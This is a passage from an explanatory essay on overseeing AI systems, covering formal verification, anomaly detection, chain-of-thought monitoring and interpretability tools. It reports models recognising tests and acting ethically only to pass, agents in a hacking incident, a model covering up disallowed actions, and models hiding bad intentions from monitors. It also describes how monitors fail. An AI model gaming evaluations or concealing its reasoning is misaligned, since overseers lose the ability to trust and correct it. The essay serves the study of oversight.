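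This last argument is not enough, because the AI's predictions could come from a network that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model list everything a person might do, without predicting which, and that the verifier check every case. This keeps the model readable but can make the specification impossible to meet. For example, a self-driving car might be unable to drive at all if it had to be safe whatever any pedestrian did.

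The specification is just as difficult. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a formal ban on harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that an AI never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. But checking this would require reading the AI's beliefs, which again means interpreting its internals.

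Dalrymple later led Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas at the British government's research agency ARIA. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published that November, the programme's leadership explained why it had abandoned the selection of a team for machine-learning research. The programme also widened its work on tools from controlling physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work very quickly. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme will apply these tools to cybersecurity, and Dalrymple is now its technical advisor.

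This is a sensible change, since people can often specify precisely what a piece of software should do without modelling much of the outside world. But it moves the programme towards problems where proofs already work well, and a guarantee for a general-purpose AI that deals with people is still a proposal.

### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Most of what AI systems do comes with no proof, so overseers have to judge the systems in other ways. Many researchers think this requires an account of the model's internals. They argue that tests can't cover every situation a model will meet, and that people can predict what it will do in the others only if they know why it acts as it does. They add that the account has to be faithful, because one that only fits the model's past outputs could fail in a new situation.

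Tests certainly have this weakness. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. In the 2025 post announcing their team's change of focus, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations linked to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. More tests of the same kind would probably not have exposed the problem.

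It is less clear how much people need to know about a model's reasons. An explanation can help them predict its behaviour, as when researchers used a circuit for closing brackets to predict an error they had never seen. But Lindsey's team found the direction for recognising tests by comparing activations on a single pair of prompts, without having to explain how the model recognised a test or how this changed its behaviour. Knowing why the model took one action also doesn't establish what it will do next, since a different mechanism may matter in a new situation.

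Whether the account has to be faithful depends on what overseers want to do with it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave models factual questions with and without a hint that appealed to an authority. A monitor could tell whether the hint had changed a model's answer, at least in a small set of cases. However, a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, and seven kinds of internal analysis did not reveal a compact mechanism behind the change. So people can detect this behaviour without knowing what causes it, but they would need to know more to predict which other hints would change a model's answer.

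### Explanations that only machines can read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a use for explanations that nobody reads, though people who argue for explaining a model's internals usually assume that someone will read the explanation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical vault containing a diamond and several cameras, and a network that predicts very well what the cameras will show. The network might predict the same picture of the diamond either because the diamond will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras.

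In ARC's plan, a program first looks for an explanation of why the network predicts a picture of the diamond in ordinary cases, when people are confident that the diamond is safe. It then checks whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction and raises an alarm if it doesn't. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* lists a second use for such explanations, estimating the probability of extreme network behavior that is too rare to show up in tests.

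An alarm would mean only that the network's reason was unusual. If a power cut switched the vault to its backup cameras, the reason might change even though nobody had touched the diamond. One of the plan's central problems is how to relate such anomalies to bad behaviour, which Mark Xu of ARC discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). The program could also miss a theft if the explanation were as loose as "the cameras will show a diamond", because that also covers tampering and would never trigger an alarm.

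Someone also has to check the explanation. Software could do much of this, just as Lean's kernel checks proofs that nobody has read. But people would have to decide what counts as the same reason and confirm that the cases treated as ordinary really were. If a thief had swapped the diamond for a fake before the first recording, the program would treat the fake as normal. So people would need to understand how the examples were chosen and how an anomaly is defined, much as they need to understand the statement of a theorem.

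ARC can't yet produce a full explanation of this kind even for its trained network with 432 weights. Simpler detectors look for unusual patterns in activations without explaining them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many kinds of these detectors on models with deliberately trained quirks. Some separated normal from anomalous cases very well on particular tasks, but none was reliable across all of them.

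### Models' written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI models can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. After OpenAI's agents were involved in a hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said its monitoring system would probably have caught them if it had been running.

Developers can train models to write more readable answers. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a "prover-verifier game" on school mathematics problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model learned to write correct solutions that convinced the verifier and, in a separate role, wrong ones that fooled it. Over several rounds, people with limited time became better at checking the solutions from the helpful role. But this training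 improved the larger model's accuracy less than training for correct answers alone did. The game also rewarded solutions for being correct and convincing, whether or not they described how the model had reached its answer.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a related idea to measure how readable a chain of thought is. It gives a weaker model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and measures how well the weaker model can continue it. This takes far fewer resources than testing human readers, but text that helps a model may not help a person. For instance, the word "lack" made two Google models give shorter answers, although a person would not guess that it meant this.

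Readable reasoning can still be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe several ways this can happen and a test for each. A model may reach an answer first and then write a justification for it. To detect this, researchers add a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. A model may also need the extra computation that comes with writing more words, even though the words don't describe that computation. Changing the words may then do little harm to the answer. Or the exact wording may carry hidden information, in which case the model's performance drops when researchers paraphrase the text.

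Developers' reports up to October 2026 suggest that monitoring is becoming harder. Davies and Bearman summarise the main findings:

| Developer | Finding |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, and it can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models, but its reasoning is still legible and informative |
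| Anthropic | Audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though the trend is improving in more powerful models |

The companies define and measure these properties differently, so readers can't use the reports to rank their models. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The most consistent change is therefore that models can leave more of their reasoning unwritten. The reasoning they do write can also be hard to read. In one incident report, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' original reasoning.

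Developers can also make reasoning less useful by penalising models for writing down bad intentions. The models may then stop mentioning those intentions but still act on them.

Readable reasoning doesn't help a monitor that can't judge whether it is correct. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models assess 59 analyses of possible security flaws, written by another model. The judges were given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their combined verdict of correct, partially correct or incorrect matched the human label 42% of the time. Answering "correct" every time would have matched it 53% of the time.

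All three judges accepted one analysis that human experts rejected. According to the analysis, a null character in the middle of a text could make a C program reserve too little memory, so that copying the text would overflow it. But a null character marks the end of a text in C, and the copying functions stop at that same character, so nothing overflows. Newer models might do better, but the judges already had all the information they needed to spot the mistake.

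### How much understanding is enough

Wolfram expects people to use AI systems much as they have always used nature. People don't know everything about how natural systems work or what they might do, but they know enough to use them. Wolfram thinks people will have to accept the same limits with AI if they want to make full use of computation, because systems as computationally sophisticated as human brains will be too complex to understand systematically.

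The history of engineering partly supports this. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Deeper theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers needed to know how a bridge carried its load, but they did not need to track every atom in it. Unlike a river or a bridge, an AI model can also behave better because it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and oversight has to account for this.

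The best reason for trying to reverse-engineer models completely is that partial tools can't rule much out. A partial tool can show that a model has a hidden goal, but if it finds none, it may have missed one. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, also objects that when researchers use a model to translate activations into sentences, that model can invent the thoughts they are trying to monitor. Yogesh thinks researchers should either commit to understanding the model they are studying or admit that they are only improving a score.

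The large interpretability teams have mostly moved towards partial tools. Smith and colleagues write that progress on full reverse-engineering had disappointed them. Dictionaries of features still reproduced activations inaccurately, with no sign that the error would disappear. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers switch off a part, which hides what that part normally does. The team saw no sign that readable designs would become efficient enough for the best models. It still considers full reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers, but wants them to judge it by results on practical tasks. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, went further in an interview with Wiblin, saying he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

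OpenAI's 2025 work on sparse networks still aimed to trace whole computations, though in models much smaller than its products. In a December 2026 explanation of Anthropic's change of priorities, Lindsey writes that more of a model's thinking may soon happen outside its written reasoning, so developers need tools that inspect activations directly. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which Claude attacked real systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

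Partial tools have already helped with such questions. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, reports that natural language autoencoders helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason, and the autoencoders' descriptions helped trace this to badly formed training data. The descriptions also suggested that the model recognised more than 5% of cases as tests in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, its written output never mentioned this. The tool also gave a rate of about 4% for ordinary use, where there was no test to recognise, so a rate just above 5% would be weak evidence that the model recognised tests.

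Smith and colleagues want researchers to test their tools on problems with known answers. In one experiment, a team trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers tried to find it without knowing what it was. Experiments like this can also show how much to trust a tool that finds nothing. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and our tool finds 90% of planted goals with no false alarms. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%.

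That calculation assumes that goals that arise by accident are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be false. Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people without making any.
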